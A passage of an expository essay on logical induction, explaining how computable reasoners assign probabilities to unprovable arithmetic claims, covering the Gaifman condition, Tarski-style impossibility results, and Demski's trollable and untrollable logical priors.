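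If the limiting probability of the universal claim is 0.9, then on a late enough day n the agent gives a probability of about 0.1 to the claim that prg misbehaves somewhere, but nowhere up to f(n). This holds for every computable f, so the agent's remaining doubt is eventually about failures beyond any bound that a program can compute. The sceptic who checks inputs in order had to place most of the probability of failure in some finite stretch only because a failure would have to occur at an ordinary number, which the agent reasoning from PA cannot assume.

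The same argument works for consistency. If PA is consistent, then for any computable f, the probability the agent assigns on day n to "no proof of a contradiction from PA has f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine showing the agent a program that, on each input, tries a new method of finding a contradiction. The agent learns to expect every attempt to fail, however long each one takes to run.

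The result extends to theories stronger than the agent's own. If ZFC is consistent, an agent that reasons from PA learns that ZFC, which proves much that PA cannot, has no proof of a contradiction within f(n) symbols.

Garrabrant and colleagues concede that these results are unimpressive alone, because an algorithm could achieve them by trusting every theory until it found a contradiction. That algorithm would do badly on a list of inconsistent theories whose shortest contradictions were extremely long. But if an efficient program can write out the list, the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to the nth theory being inconsistent tends to 1, because PA can prove each inconsistency.

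We can also restate the universal claim as a claim about halting. Suppose a search program runs prg on 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops when it finds an output other than 0, 1 or 2. The universal claim is true exactly when this search never stops. If the agent's limiting probability for the claim is 0.9, its limiting probability that the search eventually stops is 0.1. But for any computable f, its probability on day n that the search stops within f(n) steps tends to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues put such programs in the "don't hold your breath" category, which also includes some programs that halt after an extremely long time.

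Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Good predictions are still possible for many families of programs. If an efficient program lists programs that all halt, a logical inductor learns in a timely manner to expect each of them to halt. If it lists programs that PA can prove run forever, the inductor learns not to expect them to halt. The search through prg's outputs belongs to neither group.

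### Whether each new output should raise the probability

Mathematicians usually become more confident in a conjecture when more cases check out. The forum question *How much is known about the “inference rules” of logical induction?* uses the Collatz conjecture as an example. The conjecture is that if we start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, we eventually reach 1. Computers have checked a vast number of starting values. The question proposes two rules for updating on such checks and asks whether logical inductors follow them:

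- Observing a true instance should not make the universal claim less likely.
- As the agent conditions on more and more instances, the probability of the universal claim should tend to 1.

In the limit, every instance of the claim about prg already has probability 1, so conditioning on any finite number of them makes no difference. If the universal claim has a limiting probability of 0.9, it stays at 0.9. The second rule therefore fails for any independent universal claim. A reply to the question traced the failure to nonstandard numbers.

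Before the limit, an instance can still be uncertain. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.6 to the universal claim and 0.98 to the unsettled sentence "prg(50) is 0, 1 or 2". If its probabilities were coherent, conditioning on the instance would raise the probability of the universal claim to 0.6/0.98, or about 0.612, in line with Pólya's pattern.

A logical inductor's prices need not be coherent on any particular day, so dividing the price of "A and B" by the price of B can give a conditional probability above 1. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the inductor has not yet learned by day 17 how "and" works for two sentences, A and B. It gives 0.12 to "A and B" but only 0.01 to B, so the probability of A given B would be 12. Their definition of conditional probability caps such results at 1.

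These errors disappear over time for the sentences about prg. For every n, PA proves that the universal claim is equivalent to the conjunction "the universal claim holds and prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2". The difference between the prices of these two sentences on day n therefore tends to 0, while the price of the nth instance tends to 1. The conditional price of the universal claim given the nth instance is the price of the conjunction divided by the price of the instance, so conditioning changes the price of the universal claim by an amount that tends to 0. The first rule therefore holds approximately in the long run, but confirming the nth instance can't raise the probability of the universal claim by much when n is large.

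The black-box agent that initially gave the universal claim a probability of 0.1 reached 0.999 after 10,000 random tests because its alternative hypotheses predicted that failures would be common. In the limit, the logical inductor's remaining alternatives all predict that every ordinary input will give 0, 1 or 2, so successful tests cannot distinguish them from the universal claim.

### Agents that settle on different values

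Two logical inductors that use the same axioms and receive the same theorems on the same days can converge to different probabilities for the universal claim. We can choose any fraction strictly between 0 and 1 and build a logical inductor whose probability for the claim converges to it.

To get a probability of 0.9 for the universal claim, we add one trader to the combined trader that the algorithm prices against. Each day, if the claim's price is p, this trader buys 0.9 − p shares, or sells p − 0.9 shares if p is above 0.9. At a price of 80 cents, it buys a tenth of a share, which gains 2 cents in worlds where the claim is true and loses 8 cents in worlds where it is false.

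With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the trader's average gain over these results is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1 cent. At any price p, this average is (0.9 − p)² dollars, which is never negative.

The algorithm prevents the combined trader from gaining more than $1, and the ordinary traders within it lose at most $2. The special trader therefore gains at most $3, whether the claim is true or false. Its weighted average gain over all days is also at most $3, so the sum of (0.9 − p)² over all days cannot exceed 3, which is possible only if the price p tends to 0.9.

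The extra trader doesn't make the agent exploitable. Its average gain is never negative, and it gains at most $3 in worlds where the claim is true, so it loses at most $27 in the other worlds. The ordinary traders' gains are therefore still limited.

The method extends to any finite collection of sentences. Given any coherent probabilities for them, some logical inductor has limiting probabilities as close to those as we like. The limits of logical inductors are therefore dense among coherent probability assignments, where closeness is measured on finitely many sentences at a time.

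A limiting probability of 0.9 for the consistency of PA therefore reflects the algorithm's design, and should not persuade anyone who started with a different algorithm. The criterion still restricts how the probabilities of independent sentences relate to each other. For example, PA proves that if ZFC is consistent, then so is PA, so an agent that gives 0.9 to the good behaviour of prg can give at most 0.9 to the good behaviour of the corresponding program for ZFC.

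When two logical inductors disagree, averaging their prices can produce prices that a trader can exploit. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* gives a counterexample, using sentences that are each true exactly when the first agent prices them below 50 cents on a certain day. The first agent's prices for these sentences approach 50 cents. The second agent has to withstand traders with much more computing time, that can compute the first agent's prices, so its prices approach a dollar for the true sentences and 0 for the false ones. The average is close to 75 cents for a true sentence and 25 cents for a false one. A trader can buy the sentences priced near 75 cents and sell those priced near 25 cents, earning about 25 cents each time.

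### Adopting stronger axioms

An agent that comes to accept the consistency of PA can add it as an axiom. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if we condition a logical inductor's prices on a sentence every day, the conditional prices form a logical inductor for the original axioms plus that sentence. Conditioning on "PA is consistent" therefore raises the limiting probability of the universal claim about prg from 0.9 to 1.

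Non-dogmatism has a practical justification, because conditioning on a new axiom requires dividing by its probability, and the result could be meaningless if that probability had fallen to 0. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes non-dogmatism as an inductive property because it lets an agent condition on sentences it has not yet seen proved or disproved.

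By the same theorem, the agent can adopt the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", which PA cannot refute. It would then be certain in the limit that prg outputs 3 on some input, and no output of prg on an ordinary input could refute this belief. But it would still learn to predict that each new output will be 0, 1 or 2, and its probability on day n that this holds for all inputs up to f(n) would still tend to 1.

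A comment on Garrabrant's post argues that accepting the consistency of PA also barely changes what an agent expects its own future prices to be, for any sentence and any computable schedule of later days. This makes sense because those prices are outputs of a program, and PA can already prove the value of each one.

An agent that adopts a stronger theory has the same problem with a different program. Let T be PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent", and let the new program be a version of prg that outputs 3 when its input encodes a contradiction in T. An agent that adopts T is certain that the original prg behaves, but its limiting probability that the new program behaves is still strictly between 0 and 1.

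### Infinitely many axioms

Many theories have infinitely many axioms. PA is one of them, because its principle of induction supplies an axiom for each property that a formula can express. Suppose an agent starts with only the rules of logic and gives each axiom of PA an independent probability of 1/2. It would give the first 20 axioms together a probability of about one in a million, and the probability of the first n would tend to 0 as n grows. The agent could condition on any finite number of axioms, but it would still give PA as a whole probability 0.

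Uniform non-dogmatism rules this out. If a program can enumerate a list of sentences, and the whole list is consistent with the agent's axioms, then there is a single number ε above 0 such that every sentence on the list has a limiting probability of at least ε. If the nth sentence is the conjunction of the first n axioms of PA, for example, the limiting probability is at least ε for every n.

The proof again uses one trader for each whole number k. This trader buys sentences from the list when they cost less than 1/(k+1) dollars, up to a total of k + 1 shares, so it spends at most a dollar. Because the whole list is consistent, some plausible world makes every sentence on it true, and in that world the trader gains at least k dollars. If the limiting probabilities on the list came arbitrarily close to 0, every one of these traders would buy all its shares, and a combination of them would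 exploit the agent.

An agent can therefore start from pure logic and condition on one more axiom of PA each day, and it will be a logical inductor over PA. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast this with Solomonoff's method of prediction. If we number all sentences and use that method to predict the sequence of their truth values, it assigns probability 0 to PA as a whole, so conditioning on more and more axioms can produce nonsense.

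The theorem also covers the endless series of programs like prg. The behavior of prg is tied to the consistency of PA, that of the next program to the consistency of T, that of the one after to the consistency of T plus the axiom "T is consistent", and so on. An agent that reasons only from PA can't prove that any of them always behaves. But a program can list all these universal claims, and they are consistent with PA, so the agent's limiting probability that the first n claims all hold is at least some fixed positive number, however large n is.

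## Why certainty about true universal claims conflicts with other demands

In the limit, a logical inductor is certain of every finite conjunction of instances about prg but still doubts the universal claim. In 1964 Haim Gaifman proposed a condition that forbids this. Let P assign probabilities to sentences, and let φ(x) be a property such as "prg(x) is 0, 1 or 2". The Gaifman condition is

P(for all x, φ(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(φ(0) and φ(1) and … and φ(n)).

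In any coherent assignment, the left side is at most the right, because the universal claim implies each conjunction. The condition also requires the two sides to be equal.

### The case for the condition

If prg ever outputs 3, it does so on some particular number. Someone who has checked every number and never seen a 3 should therefore be certain that prg never outputs 3.

The black-box agent, which gave the universal claim a prior of 0.1, could approach certainty by checking outputs only because its prior probability that the first n instances are all true falls to 0.1 as n grows. If that probability had levelled off at 0.2, the agent's probability for the claim would never have risen above 0.5, however many outputs it checked.

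Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, prove that the Gaifman condition is necessary for this kind of learning and show that it is not sufficient. Suppose an agent thinks each raven is black with probability 1/2, independently of the others. After seeing a thousand black ravens, it still gives the next one a probability of 1/2, and it is certain that a non-black raven exists. It meets the Gaifman condition for "all ravens are black" because both sides of the condition's equation are 0. To learn, it also needs a prior above 0 for the universal claim.

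### A construction that satisfies it

Hutter and colleagues use what they call separating models to build an assignment with both properties. In a separating model, every false universal claim has a counterexample with a name in the language. The models of PA in which prg outputs 3 are not separating, because prg outputs 3 only on nonstandard numbers, which have no names.

The construction lists all sentences that have a separating model. For the ith sentence, it picks one separating model in which the sentence holds and gives that model a weight of 1/(i(i+1)). The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1. The probability of any sentence is the total weight of the chosen models in which it holds.

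Every sentence on the list has a probability above 0 because it is true in at least one chosen model. The Gaifman condition holds because each model in which a universal claim fails contains a named counterexample. As more instances are added to the conjunction, it becomes false in more of these models, and the total weight of the models where the conjunction holds but the universal claim fails shrinks to 0.

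No program can carry this out, because it would have to determine which sentences have separating models and which other sentences hold in each model it picks, and both questions are undecidable. Hutter and colleagues describe a reasoning agent that uses their probabilities, but they call it fictitious for this reason and leave open how to approximate it.

The Gaifman condition also makes an agent assign probability 0 to some sentences that could be true. Suppose a language has one name, Alice, and one property, being tall. "Alice is tall, but someone is not" is true in a room where Alice is tall and another person is not. But because Alice is the only named person, the condition makes "everyone is tall" exactly as probable as "Alice is tall", so the probability that Alice is tall and someone else is not must be 0.

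Hutter and colleagues also exclude from the language an operator that turns descriptions into names, because it would allow names for nonstandard numbers. If "the smallest input on which prg misbehaves, or 0 if there is none" counted as a name, the claim that prg behaves on that input would be equivalent to the universal claim. The condition would then hold automatically and no longer force the agent to learn anything from ordinary inputs.

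### From universal claims to every truth of arithmetic

The Gaifman condition applies to every formula of arithmetic, including those with further quantifiers ("for all" and "there is"). Together with coherence over PA, it determines every probability. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove this in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, working up one level of quantifiers at a time.

A finite calculation can settle the simplest sentences, such as "prg(4) is 0, 1 or 2". Coherence already requires probability 1 for the true ones and 0 for the false ones.

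If a universal claim about such sentences is true, every instance has probability 1, and so does every finite conjunction of instances. The Gaifman condition then gives the claim probability 1. If the claim is false, some instance has probability 0, and so does every conjunction that includes it, so the claim has probability 0. A sentence that begins with "there is" is the negation of a universal claim, so its probability also matches its truth value.

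"prg outputs 2 infinitely often" means that for every m, there is an n above m with prg(n) = 2, so it has two quantifiers. Replacing m with a particular number, say 1,000, leaves a sentence with one quantifier, whose probability the previous step has already fixed. If these sentences are true for every m, all their conjunctions have probability 1. If one is false, every conjunction that includes it has probability 0.

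"The share of 2s among prg's outputs tends to 0.315" has three quantifiers: for every margin, there is a point after which the share always stays within that margin. The same reasoning applies, because fixing the margin leaves a sentence with two quantifiers. Any sentence of arithmetic is provably equivalent in PA to a finite string of quantifiers in front of a condition that a calculation can check, so repeating the argument covers every sentence of arithmetic.

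The only assignment that is coherent over PA and satisfies the Gaifman condition therefore gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. An agent that adopts it has no uncertainty about prg, the consistency of PA or ZFC, or any other arithmetical question.

### Why no program can converge to it

Suppose a program outputs a probability for each sentence every day, and these probabilities converge to the assignment just described. A sentence is then true exactly when, from some day onwards, the program's probability for it stays above 1/2. A formula of arithmetic can express this condition, since it concerns only the program's outputs, so arithmetic would be able to define its own truth.

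Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that this is impossible. His proof uses Gödel's method for writing sentences that refer to their own code numbers. Here the relevant sentence is:

"On infinitely many days, the agent gives this sentence a probability of at most 1/2."

If the sentence is true, the agent's probability for it tends to 1, so the probability is at most 1/2 on only finitely many days and the sentence is false. If the sentence is false, the probability tends to 0, so it is at most 1/2 on infinitely many days and the sentence is true. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the program cannot exist.

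Even a machine that could decide whether any given program halts would fail on the same sentence, because arithmetic could still describe its outputs. Mercier and colleagues state the general result that no formula of arithmetic, however many quantifiers it has, defines such an assignment. They add that Gaifman and Marc Snir essentially stated this in 1982, without a proof.

A logical inductor must also assign probabilities to the self-referential sentence, but they need not converge to its truth value. If PA proved the sentence, its probability would tend to 1 and the sentence would be false. If PA refuted it, its probability would tend to 0 and the sentence would be true. Assuming PA proves only truths, it therefore neither proves nor refutes the sentence, and non-dogmatism keeps the limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1.

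### Certainty about universal claims alone

The proof that uses Tarski's theorem applies the Gaifman condition at every level of quantifiers. A weaker condition would cover only true universal claims whose instances a program can check, such as the one about prg, and require the agent to become certain of those.

MIRI's *New report* (2014) announces a theorem about this conflict that Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in July 2013. If computable probabilities always converge, converge to 1 on every true universal claim, and satisfy some plausible coherence properties, then they must have arbitrarily low limits on some short true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that …" (called Π2 sentences).

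A variant of the sentence used against Tarski-style definitions gives a short route to this conclusion:

"On infinitely many days, the agent gives this sentence a probability of at most 1%."

Suppose the sentence is false. Then from some day onwards, the agent's probability for it stays above 1%. This is a universal claim, because we can check any given day by running the agent. Since the claim is true, the agent becomes certain of it. But the claim implies that the sentence is false, so a minimally coherent agent's probability for the sentence must tend to 0. That probability would then fall below 1%, which contradicts the assumption.

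The sentence is therefore true. Its probability is at most 1% on infinitely many days and converges, so the limit is also at most 1%. The 1% threshold is arbitrary, since a similar true sentence exists for one in a million and for every smaller threshold.

A single sentence can state that all of these hold, for the thresholds 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. That sentence is true and implies each of them, so its probability can be no higher than any of the thresholds and must be 0. An agent that becomes certain of every true universal claim therefore also becomes certain that some more complicated truth is false.

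Garrabrant and colleagues summarize the theorem as saying that no computable process can converge to beliefs that are non-dogmatic, certain of true universal claims, and coherent in even a very weak sense. They also state that if the beliefs must be fully coherent in the limit, no computable process can converge to certainty about true universal claims, even without requiring non-dogmatism.

### Believing every universal claim until it fails

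An agent seems to avoid all this if it gives every universal claim probability 1 and changes this to 0 when it finds a counterexample. This rule is computable, and it is right in the limit about every universal claim because the agent eventually finds a counterexample to each false one. The agent is right about "prg outputs only 0, 1 or 2" from the first day.

The agent runs prg on the first three inputs and gets 1, 0 and 2. No output has yet contradicted the claims that prg never outputs 1 after the first input, never outputs 0 after the second and never outputs 2 after the third, so the agent is certain of all three. It is also certain that every output is 0, 1 or 2, which leaves no possible value for prg(4).

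Each new 2 refutes one of these beliefs, and another of the same kind replaces it. Every day, the agent is certain that the latest 2 was the last. If its beliefs respected implication, it would also have to be certain every day that prg outputs 2 only finitely often, which is false if the digits of π are as unpredictable as they seem.

The Sawin–Demski theorem shows that no computable patch to the rule can work for all sentences like "prg outputs 2 infinitely often", even one that treats them separately and ignores the implication. An agent that keeps the rule must either let its beliefs contradict each other even in the limit, be certain of some falsehoods, or decline to give probabilities to sentences with more than one quantifier.

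### Fixing the numbers in advance

Mercier and colleagues approach the conflict from the study of scientific reasoning. In 1956 the philosopher Hilary Putnam asked for a system of inductive logic whose language could express scientific hypotheses and whose probabilities were in some sense accessible. Ideally, a learning machine could compute the system.

Gaifman and Snir made a rich enough language by adding symbols for empirical properties to arithmetic. All their models use the ordinary natural numbers, which makes sense if observations come in a sequence, with one number for each. Even someone who thinks the world contains more than such a sequence can cover may say that inductive logic only has to help with the things we will come across.

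Mercier and colleagues argue that this choice entails the Gaifman condition. If every model contains only ordinary numbers, a universal claim holds in a model exactly when all its numbered instances do. Removing the models that fail the first instance, then those that fail the second, and so on, leaves the models in which the claim holds. The claim's probability is then the limit of the probabilities of the finite conjunctions of its instances. So an agent that gives up the condition cannot require "number" to mean an ordinary number in every model it considers.

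The last step needs countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them holds. Ordinary coherence requires this only for finitely many possibilities. Suppose some property B holds of every number but one, and the agent gives each number probability 0 of being the exception. Finite additivity allows this. "B(0) and … and B(n)" then has probability 1 for every n, although "for all x, B(x)" has probability 0 and every model contains only ordinary numbers. Mercier and colleagues take countable additivity from a lemma they credit to Gaifman and Snir, while Hutter and colleagues say that the Gaifman condition ensures it for separating models. The proof of the entailment therefore seems to assume something very close to its conclusion.

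This gap makes no difference for prg. Because prg involves no unknown property, fixing the numbers and their arithmetic leaves a single model, so every true sentence has probability 1.

### Using provability instead of truth

To avoid the impossibility result, Mercier and colleagues replace truth in the standard natural numbers with provability. Their axioms amount to coherence over Peano arithmetic without the Gaifman condition.

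A program can converge to a coherent assignment of probabilities. Suppose we go through a list of all sentences and accept each one unless PA, together with the sentences already accepted, refutes it, in which case we accept its negation. The result is a completion of PA, and giving probability 1 to its members and 0 to all other sentences is coherent. A program cannot tell for certain that no refutation exists, but it can assume so, keep searching, and, if it finds one, switch to the negation and redo the later choices. Each sentence's status changes only finitely many times.

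The completion includes whichever comes first in the list, the universal claim about prg or its negation, because PA neither proves nor refutes the claim. Mixing several completions with different weights gives probabilities between 0 and 1, and these can change when the agent conditions on new information.

However, no program can compute a coherent assignment outright. Suppose a program could calculate the probability of any sentence to any accuracy. It could then go through all sentences in turn and keep either the sentence or its negation, so that everything kept so far had a joint probability above 0. At least one choice always works, and the calculation would eventually reveal one. Since PA refutes nothing that has a positive probability, the kept sentences would form a computable completion of PA, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

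Rising lower bounds would be no easier to compute than the probabilities themselves. A lower bound on the probability of a sentence's negation gives an upper bound on the probability of the sentence, so lower bounds for all sentences would determine every probability.

Mercier and colleagues consider a probability inaccessible if a program can only converge to it. At any finite stage, the current value may be far from the limit, and nobody can tell whether it is too high or too low. They contrast this with statistics, where methods also have only long-run guarantees but often have known rates of convergence.

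Logical inductors are consistent with these results. Their prices are computable every day, so they cannot be coherent over PA on any day. Their limiting probabilities are coherent, so no program can compute them. Logical inductors also have guarantees about their daily prices, such as provability induction. These guarantees do not resolve the complaint about rates of convergence, but they make the daily prices more than arbitrary steps towards an uncomputable limit.

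Mercier and colleagues end by asking for a computable probability function that learns logically, and suggest allowing inconsistent worlds. Garrabrant and colleagues use a similar device, plausible worlds, to value a trader's shares.

### Which demand to give up

Hutter and colleagues give up computability to get an ideal prior that can confirm any universal hypothesis with a separating model. They argue that results about infinite limits can guide the search for good priors in finite cases. A program might approximate their probabilities for some useful collection of sentences, but once the agent accepts PA, no program can converge to them for all arithmetic sentences.

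Gaifman and Snir keep certainty about arithmetical truth and require only that probabilities be definable for quantifier-free empirical sentences. They argue that arithmetic is there to help express empirical hypotheses, so they can treat its truths as background. Mercier and colleagues reply that this abandons the purpose of having a rich language. The approach also would not help with prg, because the uncertain sentences there are arithmetical.

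Coherence is another candidate. Mercier and colleagues suggest requiring only that an agent be certain of B once it has learned A and that A implies B. This requirement doesn't cover implications the agent has not yet noticed, so it suits a reasoner with limited time. An agent that believes universal claims until they fail goes further and tolerates open contradictions. That might be acceptable to someone who only wanted to know which claims a single run could refute, but it makes the agent useless for predicting prg(4).

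Garrabrant and colleagues give up the Gaifman condition because they want beliefs that a program can approximate, that become coherent and that do not rule out any axiom PA does not refute. For predicting a program, this condition seems the least harmful one to give up. The agent still learns to predict each new output, and it can become certain of the universal claim about prg by adopting a new axiom. It cannot do the same for every true universal claim, because any program that lists all the true ones also lists some false ones.

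## Updating on proofs, and why their order matters

A logical inductor changes its prices so that traders cannot profit. A more familiar way to learn is to use Bayes's theorem. The agent starts with a prior probability for every sentence and conditions on each theorem when someone proves it. For prg, the agent would choose a prior before seeing any proofs, and each new theorem of PA could then raise or lower the probability of the universal claim.

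A program can update on proofs only if it can compute its prior, and its beliefs can then depend heavily on which proofs arrive first.

### A theory built from random sentences

In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Abram Demski defines a prior using a random process that builds a theory one sentence at a time. A simple random grammar produces candidate sentences, favouring short ones. The process runs forever, keeping each candidate that is consistent with everything kept so far. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that the process ever keeps it.

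To apply this to prg, we can put the axioms of PA on the list first. The grammar eventually produces every sentence, and the process keeps each theorem of PA because it never contradicts the list. Every theorem therefore has probability 1. The process also eventually draws the universal claim about prg, its negation or some other sentence that settles the matter, and chance determines which comes first. Demski proves that the resulting probabilities are coherent.

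No program can compute these prior probabilities, because no program can always tell whether a list is consistent. Demski's approximation generates one random list after another, spends longer checking each new list for contradictions, and backtracks when it finds one. The fraction of lists that contain a given sentence tends to the sentence's prior probability. To update, an agent needs conditional probabilities, which are ratios of two prior probabilities. Mercier and colleagues point out that a program can converge to these ratios too, but still cannot tell how close it is.

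The prior also handles statistics badly. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn, 2013) describes a problem first raised by Paul Christiano. Suppose the axioms say nothing about some property of numbers, and the agent learns that exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10^100 have it. The agent should then give each of these numbers a probability of about 0.9 of having it. But the random process is equally likely to draw "n has the property" and its negation. This continues for about 2 × 10^99 numbers, until the negations have used up the 10% allowed and all the remaining numbers must have the property. Numbers with short descriptions come up early, so the agent gives the number 1 a probability of about 0.5, in effect treating simple numbers as more likely to be exceptions to statistical rules.

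We can make the prior computable by checking only for contradictions in the logic of "and", "or" and "not". A truth table can find any such contradiction in a finite list of sentences. The agent then doesn't start out certain of PA's theorems, and learns each one by conditioning on it when its proof arrives.

### Halving the odds with true statements

Suppose an agent of this kind gives the universal claim about prg a probability of 1/2. It hasn't computed the 87,653rd decimal digit of π, so it also gives "the digit is odd" a probability of 1/2, independently of the claim. Let us say that the digit is odd. (If it is even, swap the two words in what follows.) Someone who has computed the digit proves to the agent:

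"If prg outputs only 0, 1 or 2, then the 87,653rd digit of π is odd."

This conditional is a theorem of PA, since any conditional with a provable conclusion is provable, and we learn nothing about prg from it. But the agent started by giving equal probability to four combinations, with the claim true or false and the digit odd or even. The theorem rules out the combination in which the claim is true and the digit is even. The claim is true in only one of the remaining three, so its probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

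The odds of the claim have gone from 1:1 to 1:2, and a similar theorem about another digit halves them again.

| Theorems learned | Odds of the universal claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1:2 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 1:4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1:32 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 1:1,024 | 0.001 |

Reversing this trick raises the odds. The theorem "If prg outputs something else on some input, then this digit is odd" rules out half the cases in which the claim is false, so the odds double. Ten such theorems about new digits bring the odds back to even, and ten more bring them to 1,024:1.

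Demski calls someone who manipulates an agent in this way a troll. His post *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) includes a theorem showing that the problem extends beyond digits of π, and he credits the proof mainly to Scott Garrabrant. The theorem covers any computable prior that respects "and", "or" and "not" and gives no theorem of PA probability 0. For any sentence x with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a theorem y such that learning "x implies y" at least halves the odds of x.

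The proof needs a theorem y whose probability given x is at most 1/2. Suppose there were none, so that every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given x. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2 given x. A program could then separate theorems from refutable sentences by computing these probabilities. But it is a known result of logic that no program can answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable sentence while also giving some answer to every other sentence. So a suitable y exists. (If the program can only approximate its probabilities, the same argument gives a y with a probability of at most 0.51, which is nearly as damaging.)

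Learning "x implies y" removes the cases in which x is true and y is false, which contain at least half of x's probability. It removes no cases in which x is false. The updated probabilities meet the same conditions as the original ones, so the troll can repeat this step as many times as it likes.

Each step resembles sensible reasoning. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, implies the Banach–Tarski theorem, which says that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces that fit together into two balls of the original size. Demski notes that someone who learns this may become less confident in the axiom. But a computable prior never runs out of theorems to which it assigns low probability, and a troll can use them to lower the probability of either answer to any open question.

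Conditioning on a finite set of theorems gives the same probabilities in any order. But the list of theorems never ends, and its order determines which ones the agent has seen by a given day. A troll who chooses the order can alternate longer and longer runs of theorems that lower a claim's probability with runs that raise it. Demski shows that a troll can do this even by inserting extra theorems among those the agent would have seen anyway, so that some probabilities keep returning close to both 0 and 1.

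The agent can recover from a particular trick by computing the digits involved. Once it knows that a digit is odd, both kinds of conditional about that digit are trivial. In the example, computing ten digits would bring the universal claim back to even odds. The troll then has to use digits the agent has not computed.

A troll can manipulate an agent's beliefs about sentences that have proofs the agent hasn't yet found, so the agent may be almost certain that a sentence is false until it sees the proof. This may be more worrying than strange beliefs about claims that nobody will ever settle.

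Demski had hoped to avoid such problems by having the agent condition on "PA proves y" instead of on y itself. His main theorem shows that this agent is trollable too, although the conditions for manipulating a sentence are slightly different.

### An agent that trolls itself

Demski's follow-up, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* (2016), shows that predicting the troll fails as a defence, even against a very simple troll. The idea behind the defence is that learning "x implies y" changes almost nothing if the agent is already sure it will be the next theorem.

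The troll goes through all the theorems of PA in a fixed order, y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, and presents "x implies yᵢ" for each one. If x is false, all these conditionals are true, so updating on the first n multiplies the odds of x by the probability, given x, that y₁ to yₙ are all true.

This probability must fall to 0 as n grows, and the odds of x fall with it. If it levelled off above 0, then after some number of theorems the agent would be at least 90% sure, given x, that all the later ones were true. Every theorem would then have a probability of at least 0.9, and every refutable sentence at most 0.1, so a program could again separate the two, which is impossible.

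This troll doesn't need to know anything about the agent, and the agent may have far more computing power than the troll. This result rules out a kind of prior Demski had considered, one that only a troll with more computing power than the agent could manipulate.

An agent fast enough to prove every theorem before the troll presented it would learn nothing from the troll, but its own proof search could find theorems in an equally misleading order. Demski was mainly worried about this problem, and describes the troll as a personification of a bad order of proofs inside the agent. For example, an agent might spend years working out what follows from the universal claim about prg without ever considering what follows from its negation.

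A reader of the first post suggested that the agent could always follow a proof of "x implies y" with a proof of "not-x implies y". Together, the two theorems are equivalent to y, so the agent ends up with the same probabilities as if it had learned y directly. That would undo the trick with the digits of π, but it doesn't guarantee convergence, because the agent may regard y itself as evidence about x. In 2016 Demski did not know of any order of proofs that would make such an agent's probabilities converge.

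### Certainty without a proof

*No Good Logical Conditional Probability* (Garrabrant, 2015) also uses the halving argument, to reach a result that doesn't depend on computability. Garrabrant considers functions that give every sentence a probability conditional on every consistent theory, including theories with infinitely many axioms. He shows that no such function can have two desirable properties at once: being coherent, and giving probability 1 only to sentences that the theory proves.

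Let s be a sentence that pure logic neither proves nor refutes. We start with no axioms and add one at a time. At each step, we choose a sentence r that s and the axioms so far neither prove nor refute. If "s and not-r" is more probable than "s and r", we add the axiom "s implies r". Otherwise we add "s implies not-r". Either axiom removes at least half the probability of s, so the odds of s fall by at least half.

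After n steps, the odds of s are at most 1/2^n of what they were at the start. Given the whole infinite theory, they are therefore 0, and not-s has probability 1. But the theory doesn't prove not-s. Its axioms include many consequences of s, and we chose each of them to be consistent with s and the earlier axioms.

A troll can use only theorems of PA, while this construction can use any sentence r that is still open. János Kramár objected in a comment that an agent need not be able to condition on a theory that no program can list. Choosing the next axiom requires knowing the agent's probabilities, so if no program can compute those, perhaps no program can list the theory.

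Kramár's objection works for the limiting probabilities of a logical inductor. By uniform non-dogmatism, if a program could list the theory, the probability of s together with the first n axioms would stay above some fixed positive number for every n. The construction drives that probability to 0, so no program can list the theory. The objection does not help an agent with a computable prior. Benya Fallenstein pointed out that the sentences r can be about a new symbol with no assigned meaning, which makes them easy to choose. A program that computes the agent's probabilities can then list the whole theory.

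Charlie Steiner, another commenter, called Garrabrant's requirement roughly the opposite of the Gaifman condition, which demands certainty about some claims that have no proof.

### Treating each proof as a random draw

In 2018 Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* presented a computable prior, devised by Sam Eisenstat, that no troll can manipulate without limit. Eisenstat kept the version of Demski's prior that checks only "and", "or" and "not", but interpreted its random list as the theorems the agent will see, in the order it will see them. When the agent sees its first proof, of a sentence y, it conditions on "the first sentence on the list is y" instead of "y is somewhere on the list".

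After any number of proofs, the agent expects the same random grammar to produce the rest of the list, except for sentences that the proved theorems rule out. Let μ(x) be the chance that the grammar produces x on a single draw. Whichever theorems have been proved, if they don't settle x, then x could be the next sentence on the list, so its probability is at least μ(x). Similarly, not-x could be next, so the probability of x is at most 1 − μ(not-x).

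The example with ten digits of π shows the difference. Suppose the grammar produces the universal claim and its negation with a chance of 0.01 each, and "odd" and "even" for each digit with a chance of 0.001 each. No other sentence bears on the question, so the claim starts at a probability of 1/2. The ten conditionals that lower its odds add ten ways to settle against it, because drawing the wrong parity for any digit now refutes the claim. These draws have a combined chance of only 0.01. Each draw therefore has a chance of 0.01 of settling in favour of the claim and at most 0.02 of settling against it. The claim's probability is still at least 1/3, compared with about 0.001 for the agent that conditioned on the truth of the same ten theorems.

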